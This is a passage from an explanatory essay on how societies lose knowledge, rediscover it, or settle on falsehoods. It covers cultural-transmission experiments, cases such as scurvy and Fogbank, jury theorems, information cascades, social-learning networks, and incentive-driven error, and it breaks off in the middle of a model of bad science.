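Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies copy the best expert, since many studies find that children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies only their parents, or only the majority, skill no longer depends on population size. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered that people first learn from their parents, then switch if they see somebody better. If only a fraction p of learners copies the best person, Henrich's formula gives a rate of change p times as large, but the critical population stays the same.

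That formula is optimistic, however, because it assumes that skills pass from parent to child with no average loss. If half the learners copied their parents and lost as much as everyone else does, the critical population in the worked example would jump from about 1,670 to about 2.8 million, and it would be hard to explain how small societies keep any difficult skill.

Evidence from other societies has not settled the matter. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as the risk of food shortage, and only two detected an effect of population size. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies counted inhabitants, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to test because that number is hard to measure, as Derex and Mesoudi acknowledge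 in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*.

Population size may therefore not explain why the Tasmanians lost their bone tools. But Henrich and Vaesen agree that the Tasmanians stopped making them and had not resumed when Europeans arrived more than 3,000 years later. Henrich also cites a 1912 report by W. H. R. Rivers that the people of the Torres Islands, in northern Vanuatu, had lost the art of building seaworthy canoes, even though they lived on small islands and had the materials. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands had lost it too and were slowly relearning it, but their new canoes were cruder than the old ones.

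### Loss in the laboratory

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size with a computer game. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 players saw how to draw a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net, then tried to keep producing and improving them. By the last round, 8 of the 15 pairs were drawing only arrowheads, as were 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight and 1 of the 12 groups of sixteen.

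*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. In response, *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated that a player alone would have an 80% chance of ending up with only arrowheads. If players behaved independently, the chance that everyone in a group would do so is 0.8^2, or 64%, for a pair and 0.8^16, or about 3%, for a group of sixteen. The results fit this pattern fairly well. Individual players were not significantly more likely to draw nets in large groups, so larger groups benefited mainly from having more people, at least one of whom could probably still draw a net.

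*Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* (Read and Andersson) criticizes Henrich's theory for reducing the evolution of tools to this statistical fact, that a larger population is more likely to contain somebody very skilled. That does seem too simple to explain how people invent complicated things, but it may be most of what matters for keeping what they have already invented.

Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, in *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), varied the number of teachers instead. In their first experiment, beginners learned to use image-editing software by studying the work of either one or five members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations, those with five teachers improved steadily, while those with one did not. The second experiment started with people trained as experts in knot-tying. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster with one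 teacher, and in the last generation everybody with five teachers outperformed everybody with one.

Learning from more people does not always improve a skill. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 people make paper planes, most of them after studying planes from the previous generation. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres when people saw one earlier plane, but did not reliably change when they saw two or four. People who saw more planes copied them less accurately, perhaps because they could not remember so many. Derex and Mesoudi note that participants had to study every plane and could not choose the best, whereas choice is central to Henrich's model. The experiments suggest that a larger population helps preserve a skill when learners can tell whom to copy and can ignore the rest.

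### Writings, cures and recipes

Historians can estimate the size of some losses. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont et al., 2022) estimates how many medieval stories have disappeared, using a method ecologists developed to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If a survey finds many species only once and few of them twice, it has probably missed many more. The paper treats stories as species and surviving manuscripts as sightings. Under the simplest version of the method, if 100 stories survive in one manuscript and 50 in two, at least 100² / (2 × 50), or 100, have been lost entirely.

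A study of tales of chivalry and heroism in six European languages estimated that about 68% of the works survive, but only 9% of the manuscripts. For works in English, the estimate was only about 39%. The study's method gives a minimum for the number of missing works, so the true survival rates may be lower.

The estimates imply that each work originally had about 35 manuscripts on average. If every work had had 35 copies, each with an independent 9% chance of surviving, about 96% of works would still exist. The real figure is much lower, probably because scribes copied some works often and others hardly at all, and because copies kept in the same place burned or rotted together. These works were stories, and people may have taken more care of books they needed for their jobs.

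A whole writing system can also be lost. The Mycenaean Greeks kept palace accounts in Linear B, a script of about 90 syllable signs that only a small number of scribes seem to have used. When the palaces fell, around 1200 BC, the scribes lost their work and the script fell out of use. Greeks on the mainland apparently did without writing for some four centuries, until they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. The alphabet restored writing, but no one could read the surviving Linear B tablets until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952.

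The cure for scurvy was lost even though the written records of it survived. In 1747 James Lind, a ship's surgeon, gave six different treatments to twelve sick sailors, two men to each, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice generally in 1795, and scurvy became rare on its ships. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, whose juice has much less vitamin C, and preparation and storage destroyed some of that. The navy knew that citrus juice worked but not why, so it had no way to tell that the new juice was different. Hardly anyone noticed the problem, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop. Then in 1875 scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition that carried lime juice. Doctors began to doubt the cure itself, and many came to blame tainted meat. Recovery of the lost knowledge began only in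 1907, when two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, happened to produce scurvy in guinea pigs while studying another disease.

Some knowledge is never written down. Around 2000, the United States began preparing to refurbish its W76 nuclear warheads and needed more Fogbank, a classified material it had last produced in 1989. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experienced staff had left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as well as they could, but the product was not right. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers had made Fogbank successfully without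 knowing that the impurity mattered, so better records might not have preserved that detail.

### Mill on rediscovery

The main reply is that people rediscover lost truths. John Stuart Mill gave a qualified version of it in *On Liberty* (1859). He called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood", and observed that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time. But he thought truth had an advantage, because over the ages people will generally rediscover a true opinion until it reappears at a favourable moment and gains enough strength to withstand every later attempt to suppress it.

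False opinions also come back, and some, like astrology, have kept doing so for thousands of years. The advantage Mill claimed for truth therefore belongs mainly to truths for which new evidence keeps appearing. The cure for scurvy is an example, because the disease returns whenever people go long enough without vitamin C. Knowledge of what a witness saw on a particular day is less likely to come back once lost, because the event won't happen again.

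Studies of multiple discovery give Mill a good deal of support. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 cases with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many apparently solitary discoverers turn out to have had rivals.

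These figures also give a rough idea of how often discoveries within reach are missed by everyone. If scientists make such discoveries independently and at random, a ratio of 179 pairs to 51 triples implies an average of about 0.85 discoverers per discovery, and about 43% of the discoveries within reach would have had no discoverer in the period. The true share could easily be higher or lower, since historians may overlook a second discoverer, and some discoveries are easier than others. Still, a long list of multiple discoveries is compatible with a great many missed ones.

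Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently, had also read much of the same mathematics. Cases like theirs show that a working science soon fills a gap when the surrounding knowledge is intact. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, published in 1866 and largely ignored, came back in 1900, when botanists who had done their own crossing experiments found his paper. If a society loses the surrounding knowledge as well, it has to rebuild that first. The best evidence on whether societies can do this comes from those that had little or no contact with each other. It is encouraging that people invented writing independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, but they did so thousands of years apart, and most societies never invented it.

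### Lost and found for ever

Suppose people lose a certain truth on average 500 years after finding it, and find it again on average 200 years after losing it. A full cycle averages 700 years, so they know the truth for 500/700, or about 71%, of the time. As in the model of good and bad centuries, this share never improves, because every recovery ends in another loss.

A good outcome is less likely if it depends on knowing several things at once. With ten such truths, each lost and rediscovered independently, people would know all ten only about 3.5% of the time. If rediscovery took only 34 years, as it did for Mendel's laws, people would know any one truth 94% of the time, but they would still keep losing it.

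Knowledge, like the good condition in the earlier model, lasts only if the risk of losing it shrinks fast enough. Suppose the yearly risk of losing a truth starts at 1 in 500 and falls to 1/(500 + t) after t years. The risk tends to zero, but so does the chance of still having the truth after t years, which is 500/(500 + t). If the risk falls faster, as 500/(500 + t)², the yearly risks add up to only 1 over the whole future, and the chance of never losing the truth is 1/e, or about 37%. Each rediscovery then brings another 37% chance of keeping the truth forever, so one of them will eventually last.

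Mill relied partly on rediscovery, but he also supposed that a truth which survives long enough becomes too well established for anyone to suppress. This is plausible for some truths. It is hard to imagine people giving up the wheel or the germ theory of disease while anything like present society exists. But Mill was thinking about persecution, which played no part in the navy's use of lime juice or the closing of the Fogbank plant. The cure for scurvy was also thoroughly established when the navy lost it.

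### What copying has done to the rate of loss

Writing can preserve knowledge after people stop teaching it. Archimedes wrote a treatise explaining some of his methods for finding areas and volumes. It survives in a single known manuscript, which a medieval scribe scraped down and reused for a prayer book. The Danish scholar Johan Heiberg recognised the faint text in 1906. Mathematicians had already rediscovered such methods more than two centuries earlier, when they developed calculus without the treatise.

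Printing multiplied the copies of a text. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1791 that the way to save historical records was "such a multiplication of copies, as shall place them beyond the reach of accident". But extra copies alone add less time than one might expect. If a copy lasts 200 years on average and nobody makes new ones, the last of 1,000 copies will disappear after about 1,500 years on average, and the last of a million after about 2,900.

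Recopying makes a much bigger difference. Suppose ten libraries each have a 10% chance of losing their copy of a book in any given century, and the libraries that still have it replace the missing copies at the end of the century. The book is lost only if all ten lose it in the same century, and if the losses are independent, the chance of that is one in ten billion. Digital copying makes replacement almost free and allows the libraries to be on different continents.

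In practice, though, losses are not independent, and digital copies share weaknesses that books do not have. They need electricity, working machines and software that can still read the format, and somebody has to keep paying for storage. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. Many survive in archives, but only because a few organisations chose to copy them. More copies would not have helped the Fogbank engineers learn about the impurity either, because nobody had noticed it and written it down.

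If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of an event that destroys all ten libraries' copies together, that risk is far greater than the one in ten billion. People would then lose the book about once in 100,000 years. If rediscovery still took 200 years, they would know its contents 99.8% of the time, up from 71%. But they would keep losing the book unless the risk of a shared disaster also kept falling, and making more copies doesn't reduce that risk.

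## How groups of sensible learners can settle on a falsehood

Having more people helps a society keep what it knows, and might also help it be right if individual mistakes cancel out. Condorcet expressed this second idea mathematically in 1785, in what is now called the jury theorem. But a group can reach a false conclusion even when nobody in it lies or reasons badly.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

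In the theorem, a group votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that voters' mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches one.

Suppose each voter is right 55% of the time. In a group of 101, the number of correct votes averages five more than half and typically varies by about five, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the average margin grows to 50 votes but the typical variation grows only to 16, so the majority is right 99.9% of the time. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. It is right 16% of the time with 101 voters and almost never with 1,001.

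Independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, their votes will still be correlated if they rely on the same evidence or learned the same methods. When a key witness is sincerely mistaken, most of the jury will probably be mistaken too.

Suppose the shared evidence is sound in 90% of trials, and each juror then has a 60% chance of being right. In the other 10%, the evidence is misleading, and each juror has only a 40% chance. A single juror is right 58% of the time overall. If jurors this accurate were independent, a majority of 101 would be right 95% of the time. With shared evidence, the majority is right 88% of the time, and adding jurors can never raise that above 90%, because a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict when the evidence is misleading.

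The theorem could instead assume only that jurors are independent given the evidence they share, but each juror must then be right more often than not whatever that evidence is, including when it misleads. The philosopher Franz Dietrich pointed out in 2008 that these two requirements tend to conflict, and real decisions hardly ever meet both. If we assume only that jurors are competent more often than they are incompetent, it still follows that larger groups do better, but not that they become infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating any jury theorem that implies infallibility as an argument against its own premises.

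Unlike a jury, which votes once, a civilization can collect new evidence for centuries. If the new evidence is independent of the old and reaches other people, it should eventually correct a shared mistake.

### How a cascade begins

In 1992, two papers showed how that can fail, one by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with people who face the same choice one after another. Suppose they are doctors deciding whether to adopt a new treatment, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each doctor has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. Doctors can see what earlier doctors chose, but not the evidence behind the choice.

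Ann chooses first and follows her own evidence, so Bob can work out her evidence from her choice. If his evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out, and we can assume he follows his own. So his choice also reveals his evidence.

Carol chooses third. If Ann and Bob both adopted the treatment, she knows of two pieces of evidence in its favour. Even if her own evidence is against it, the balance is two to one in favour, so she adopts it either way. Dan therefore learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and also adopts the treatment, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, a run of people who each sensibly copy those before them, so that their own evidence is never revealed. If only one of Ann and Bob had adopted the treatment, their evidence would have cancelled out, and Carol would have been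 in Ann's position.

The chance that Ann and Bob are both right is 36%, and the chance that both are wrong is 16%. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. The probability that the cascade is wrong is therefore 0.16/0.52, or about 31%. On average, fewer than four doctors use their own evidence before the cascade begins. If 1,001 doctors had published their evidence instead, the chance that most of it pointed the wrong way would be less than one in a billion.

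A wrong cascade can be broken because it rests on so little evidence. If someone publishes one more piece of evidence against the treatment, as strong as a single doctor's, the next doctor whose own evidence is unfavourable will act on it and break the cascade. Right cascades are just as fragile, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that even the possibility that the better option has changed can break a cascade, so a crowd can switch options more often than the better option changes.

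In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews the experiments and finds that laboratory groups waste information in roughly this way. Some people trust their own evidence when, according to the theory, they should copy others, which helps the people after them. But many also depart from the theory by treating each new copier as further evidence, which makes a cascade harder to break. Outside the laboratory, Juanjuan Zhang studied American patients waiting for kidney transplants, who are offered each kidney in a fixed order. She found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign that a kidney was poor and refused it too, so kidneys went unused despite a severe shortage.

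Cascades form partly because a yes-or-no choice hides how strong someone's evidence is. If every doctor announced an exact probability, later doctors could usually work out all the earlier evidence. Having many options does not by itself prevent cascades. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any point on a line, but they still copy each other because only the exactly correct point earns a reward.

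Even when people honestly tell each other their exact probabilities and agree, they may not have pooled what they know. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example with a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely. One person learns whether it is in the lower or upper half, and another learns whether it is odd or even. Asked whether the number is 1 or 4, both say 50%. They would have said 50% whatever they had learned, so neither learns anything from the other's answer, however often they repeat it. If they told each other what they had learned, they would know the number at once. If the four numbers were not equally likely, their answers would normally reveal what each had learned.

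### When private evidence is strong enough

In 2000, the economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen studied groups whose members see each other's choices but not each other's evidence. They found that such a group will eventually settle on the truth if private evidence is unbounded, meaning that however strong one person's evidence is, there is some chance that another will receive stronger evidence. Somebody will then eventually have good enough reason to defy a wrong consensus. If the strength of private evidence has a ceiling, the group can stay wrong forever.

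Suppose no single person's evidence can favour one answer by more than 3 to 1. Once earlier people's choices favour an answer by more than that, nobody has reason to go against it, so later choices add no evidence. At best, the choices then favour that answer by slightly less than 9 to 1, the odds that two pieces of the strongest possible evidence would give. The group therefore has at least a 10% chance of settling on the wrong answer, however large it is.

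With unbounded evidence, a group eventually settles on the truth with probability one, but this may take a very long time. In one example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, each person's evidence is a number s between 0 and 1, and it favours the right answer by s to 1 − s. Values near 1 are the most likely, but overwhelming evidence is still rare. Each person who joins a wrong consensus makes it look more credible to the next. The chance that the first n people all choose wrongly is about 1/(πn). This tends to zero as n grows, so somebody will eventually choose correctly, but it shrinks so slowly that the average wait for the first correct choice is infinite.

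Nobody can tell by observation whether the condition holds either, because a world with extremely rare and extremely strong evidence looks the same as one without it until somebody finds some.

A group can also avoid settling on a falsehood if some people decide without seeing anyone else's choice. Daron Acemoglu and others proved in 2011 that this can work even if such people become steadily rarer. If the nth person has a 1/n chance of seeing nobody else's choice, an endless sequence of people will include infinitely many independent choices, and the rest of the group can learn from them. But only about 14 of the first million people will choose independently. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority of even 15 such people will be right only 79% of the time.

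### Small misunderstandings

In the cases so far, people have understood each other perfectly. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, studied what happens when people are slightly wrong about each other's tastes. In their model, people get one piece of private evidence at the start and then learn only by watching what others choose. If they know how tastes vary in the population, they all learn the truth. But an arbitrarily small error about how tastes vary can make everyone certain of the same answer, whatever the truth is.

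A simplified version shows why. Suppose people are judging the quality of a new product on a scale from 0 to 100, and when everyone thinks the quality is 70, 70% of them buy it. They slightly overestimate how keen others are, so they expect 71% to buy. When only 70% do, they conclude that the quality must be 69. Now 69% buy, where they expected 70%, so they lower their estimate again, and they keep lowering it until it reaches 0. The product's actual quality doesn't affect the decline, because nobody gets new evidence about the product itself.

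A single learner who made the same one-point error in interpreting a steady stream of data about the product would have an estimate that was off by only about one point. The collapse happens because people in a group learn from choices that increasingly reflect other choices rather than the world.

Frick and colleagues note that many errors are less damaging than this and leave people with beliefs that respond to the truth, but only in a few large jumps. The danger is also smaller when there are fewer possible answers. If people only have to decide whether a product is good or bad, they can still learn the truth despite some misunderstanding. In related models where choices stay tied to the facts, small errors do little harm. The result is therefore alarming mainly for opinions that people get almost entirely from each other.

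Learners can also misunderstand the evidence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, consider two people who see the same evidence but are not quite sure what it means. Suppose Eve and Frank want to know whether an epidemic comes from virus A or virus B. Eve gives A a probability of 2/3, and Frank gives it 1/3. They watch an endless series of results from the same test. Eve is almost sure that 70% of results will be positive if the virus is A and 30% if it is B. Frank's figures are 71% and 29%. Both allow for an error of a quarter of a percentage point in these figures, and both give a one in a million chance that the test is worthless, in which case any share of the results could be positive.

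Suppose that 70% of the results are positive. Eve becomes practically certain of A. Frank expected 71%, and chance cannot explain the difference in an endless series, so he decides that the test is worthless and stays at 1/3. Whatever the rate is, at least one of them will return to their original opinion, and they will end up at least 1/3 apart. Before the testing starts, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and the other will not.

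This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because Eve and Frank come to agree completely about future test results and disagree only about the virus.

Frank's reaction is rather strange, since most people would conclude that the test was slightly less accurate than they had thought. Acemoglu and colleagues show that whether disagreement persists depends on how people treat surprises. In their main example, disagreement fades as the uncertainty shrinks if people think large errors in their assumptions are extremely unlikely, as on a bell curve. It can persist if the probability of large errors falls off more slowly. They also show that when the uncertainty is small enough, people's opinions stay close together for a long time before they separate. Scientists can often avoid the problem by trying a test on cases where they already know the answer, but they cannot do this for a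 question that comes up only once.

### When sharing results stops the search

In all these models, learners receive evidence without effort or expense. Scientists usually have to look for it, and they look where they expect to find something. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study this situation, based on a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

Suppose an established treatment cures half of all patients. A new one cures 60%, but doctors think it might cure only 40%, and they start with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of 60%. Each cure multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. If failures ever outnumber cures by three, the odds drop below even, and a doctor who wants to cure patients will return to the old treatment and gather no more evidence about the new one. For a doctor working alone, the chance of this is (0.4/0.6)³, or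 about 30%.

If ten doctors treat patients in turn and share every result immediately, they always have the same beliefs, so they act like one doctor and have a 30% chance of all abandoning the better treatment for good. If they work separately, the chance that all ten abandon it is about 1 in 190,000. On average, three will abandon it and seven will keep using it. Their records will eventually be good enough to convince the other three, if those three see them.

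Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found the same pattern in larger simulated networks. In some conditions, scientists were more reliable as a group when they knew less about each other's results, but they also took longer to agree. Zollman (2009) applied the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria, probably because his stain did not show them well. Most researchers then concentrated on stomach acid for about three decades, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Someone might plausibly have looked again sooner if fewer people had known of Palmer's result, but one case can't show how often sharing results less widely would have helped.

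Later work has narrowed the claim. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) report in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that limiting communication helps only when the problem is especially hard, with few scientists, small experiments and little difference between the options. In the worked example, if the ten doctors agreed to treat 100 patients before reconsidering, their chance of abandoning the better treatment would fall from 30% to about 1%, even with full communication. More generally, it helps if a community keeps several approaches going for a while, and there are many ways to arrange that. Wu and O'Connor (2022) add in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that these arrangements can also delay agreement on good theories. In his 2025 review, Zollman himself says there is no simple answer to whether more connections are good or bad.

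### Networks that do learn

Against all this, there are theorems in which everybody learns the truth. In one by Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011), in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, each person repeatedly gets new private evidence, updates on it by Bayes' rule, and then averages the result with their neighbours' latest opinions. This is a crude method, because it counts some opinions many times over. Even so, everyone becomes certain of the truth with probability one if four conditions hold:

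- information can pass from anyone to anyone else, directly or through others
- everyone always gives some weight to their own evidence
- at least one person gives the truth some probability at the start
- the group's evidence, taken together, can distinguish the truth from every alternative.

A group can find the answer even if no member could find it alone. One laboratory might rule out one false theory and a second might rule out another, and the network combines their work. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity* (Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri, 2020) extended the result to networks that change at random and may have arbitrarily long periods of poor contact.

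Scientific communities meet some of these conditions fairly well. Journals and conferences connect most researchers in a field, and experimenters rarely ignore their own data. Scientists also publish their measurements and methods along with their conclusions, so a simple cascade is much less likely among them than among patients who can see only that others refused a kidney. It is less certain that anyone has thought of the true theory, for the same reasons that a single learner might not have.

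Connections in science are also very unequal. In Bala and Goyal's model, a whole population can settle on a wrong answer if everyone watches a small "royal family" that does not watch everyone else. A few famous laboratories or a standard textbook could play this role. Zollman reviews experiments in which people exchanged estimates, and the groups' final estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the best-connected members. In Molavi and Jadbabaie's theorem, this inequality does no lasting harm because new evidence eventually outweighs anyone's first guess.

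The most important assumption is therefore the supply of new evidence, which is built into the model and so is not one of the four conditions. In every period, everyone receives informative evidence, whatever they believe, and knows how probable it is under each theory. If this were true of ulcer research, Palmer's negative result would have delayed the discovery only briefly. Some sciences come close to it. A telescope that surveys the whole sky records objects that astronomers were not looking for, and patients keep falling ill whatever their doctors think the cause is. Laboratory sciences are further from it, because an experiment happens only if somebody thinks it is worth doing.

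The ten doctors would be certain to learn the truth eventually if they gave the new treatment to one patient in every hundred, whatever they believed about it. But they would have to do the same for every other treatment they had given up, including the many that really are worse, and those patients would get care the doctors thought was inferior. Scientists drop most rejected theories without further tests, and the theorems do not ensure that anyone will return to one dropped by mistake.

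## The objection that the world is systematically mad

In the models so far, groups settled on falsehoods by accident. People's choices hid their evidence, or one discouraging result ended the search, but nobody gained from the mistake. A harsher objection is that people often do gain from error, so incentives and selection keep producing and protecting it. Error then becomes more entrenched with time, and greater intelligence helps those who gain from it to defend it.

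Suppose that every year, 2% of a field's true beliefs give way to false ones that somebody profits from, while researchers correct 8% of the false ones. The share of false beliefs settles at 20%, where the two flows balance. Making everyone cleverer might not lower that share. If cleverness doubles both rates, the share still settles at 20%, only sooner. If it doubles only the rate at which profitable falsehoods replace true beliefs, the share rises to 33%. The field converges on the truth only if the rate of new error becomes negligible compared with the rate of correction.

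People who call the world mad may mean a local claim, that some institutions reliably produce error while others work well; a general claim, that most of the important institutions reliably produce error; or a deep claim, that human faculties are unreliable. The local claim is surely true, but it leaves plenty of sound institutions to expose the bad ones. If the general claim is true, there may be too few sound institutions to do this, and if the deep claim is true, nobody can tell which institutions are sound.

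### Institutions that nobody inside can fix

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, describes three broad ways a civilization gets stuck. His main example is the intravenous food that American hospitals gave to babies who could not digest milk. For decades all its fat came from soybean oil, which provides very little of one type of fat that infants need, and many of the babies developed liver damage. In a study he cites, 18 of 49 such babies who stayed on soybean oil died or needed a new liver, compared with 4 of 42 who received fish oil. The soybean group was treated earlier, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. Still, in 2012 only one hospital in the country could supply the better formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

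Yudkowsky's first explanation is that the people who make decisions often do not bear the consequences. A large, conclusive study would have helped the babies, but whoever ran or funded it would have gained little, because scientists make their names with new discoveries.

He also blames information that people cannot pass on credibly. Economists usually illustrate this with used cars. The owner of a sound car worth $10,000 can't prove it is sound, so a wary buyer offers only $8,000. Owners of sound cars then stop selling, which makes the cars still for sale worse on average and buyers warier still. A doctor who knew about the fats was in a similar position to the owner of a sound car, because the public hears hundreds of urgent warnings and has no easy way to tell which are justified.

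Yudkowsky's remaining group is bad equilibria that no one can escape by acting alone. In a Nash equilibrium, no one can do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. University hiring committees look for papers in prestigious journals because the best researchers publish there, and the best researchers publish there because hiring committees look for those papers. If those journals prefer new findings to careful replications, a scientist who repeats other people's experiments will struggle to find a job, and a committee that hires such scientists will lose prestige. Everyone involved may know that a different arrangement would be better.

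The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, admires this analysis but doubts that it is needed to explain most failures. In about two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he says, the trouble was one person who could have solved the problem without losing anything and chose not to. That would make many failures less durable than the equilibria Yudkowsky describes, which persist after individuals retire.

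Later events in Yudkowsky's own cases also suggest that institutions can recover. He used to cite infections from the tubes that hospitals insert into large veins, because a five-item checklist could cut these infections by half or more. In 2015 he found that hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions and that infections had fallen by 43% nationwide. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil product in 2018, the year after his book came out. Many people died because of these errors, but neither error was permanent. We should be careful about generalizing from these cases, though, because Yudkowsky could only cite errors that someone had noticed.

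### Beliefs people hide and beliefs people enjoy

A bad institution can also survive because its critics keep quiet. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) studied what he calls preference falsification, in which people publicly support something they privately dislike. Unlike people in an information cascade, who sincerely believe that the crowd is probably right, they know they disagree but are afraid to be the first to say so.

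Suppose ten people all secretly hate their government, and each will protest only after seeing enough others do so. One will protest alone, two need to see two others protesting, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first person protests, nobody joins, and the government looks popular. If one of the two people who needed to see two others becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one, she joins. That brings in the other, then the person who needed three, and so on until all ten are protesting. All ten hated the government from the start, but a small change in one person's courage determined whether anybody could see it.

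Kuran published this theory a few months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, to almost everyone's surprise. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he recalled that weeks before the Russian Revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience he would never see the great revolution. The theory explains such surprises well but is hard to test in advance because it concerns opinions people hide.

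Kuran's account partly supports the idea that truth comes out, since views people suppress in public can survive in private and emerge quickly. But private opinion also shifts in the long run, according to the educational website Living Economics's summary of his view. Someone who has never heard anyone criticize a caste system may never think of criticizing it. Once the last private dissenters have died, there is no hidden dissent left for a triggering event to bring into the open.

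People also hold false beliefs because they enjoy them. In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2001) treats irrationality as something people consume, and argues that they indulge in it most when it harms them least, which he calls rational irrationality. In an encyclopedia entry published with Caplan's *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, he gives the example of a doctor who would like to believe that he can operate safely while drunk. The doctor gives up that belief because acting on it would soon bring lawsuits and drive away patients. But he can believe comforting nonsense about economics without being harmed by it, because his vote will almost certainly not decide an election.

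Caplan supposes that a tariff costs every voter $1,000, and that each gets $10 worth of pleasure from believing that tariffs help. If a voter has probability p of deciding the election, the false belief is worth keeping as long as 1,000 × p is less than 10, or p is below 1%. Everyone may then vote for the tariff and end up $990 worse off. Making the tariff more costly barely helps, because a voter with a one in ten million chance of deciding the election would do better to keep the belief unless the tariff cost each voter more than $100 million.

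This calculation assumes that voters care only about themselves. For a voter who cared equally about 100 million fellow citizens, the total loss would be $100 billion, and a one in ten million chance of preventing it would be worth $10,000, which is a good reason to think carefully. Caplan's theory therefore works only if people are fairly selfish, or at least don't think of their votes in this way.

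The direction of voters' errors also matters. If 90% of voters know nothing and vote at random, they split evenly in a large electorate, and the informed 10% decide the result. But if more than about 56% of the uninformed lean the wrong way, they outvote the informed even when the informed are unanimous. Caplan's evidence for such a lean comes from a 1996 survey of 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. For example, 89% of the economists attributed that year's rise in oil prices to supply and demand, compared with 26% of the public. Caplan found that high incomes, secure jobs and political ideology mostly could not explain the economists' views. He concedes that economists could still be wrong for some other reason.

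In Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objected that Caplan mistakes ignorance for irrationality. Voters who have never heard the argument for free trade are not refusing to accept it. This difference matters because teaching can cure ignorance. In Caplan's data, the most educated non-economists disagreed with economists 77% as much as the average person did, and the least educated 133% as much. Education may help, but it leaves most of the gap. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Myth of the Rational Academic*, asks why voters don't make far more irrational demands, such as that leaders consult astrologers. Caplan himself is puzzled that policy is not much worse. One possible answer is that voters notice recessions and lost wars even when they misunderstand the causes.

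### Rewards that breed bad methods

These problems may also affect scientists, even though finding errors is part of their job. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) presents a model in which science deteriorates even when every scientist is honest.

The model has 100 laboratories, which test hypotheses of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time. How often it mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one depends on its effort e, which ranges from 1 to 100. If W is the chance of detecting a true hypothesis, then

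false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

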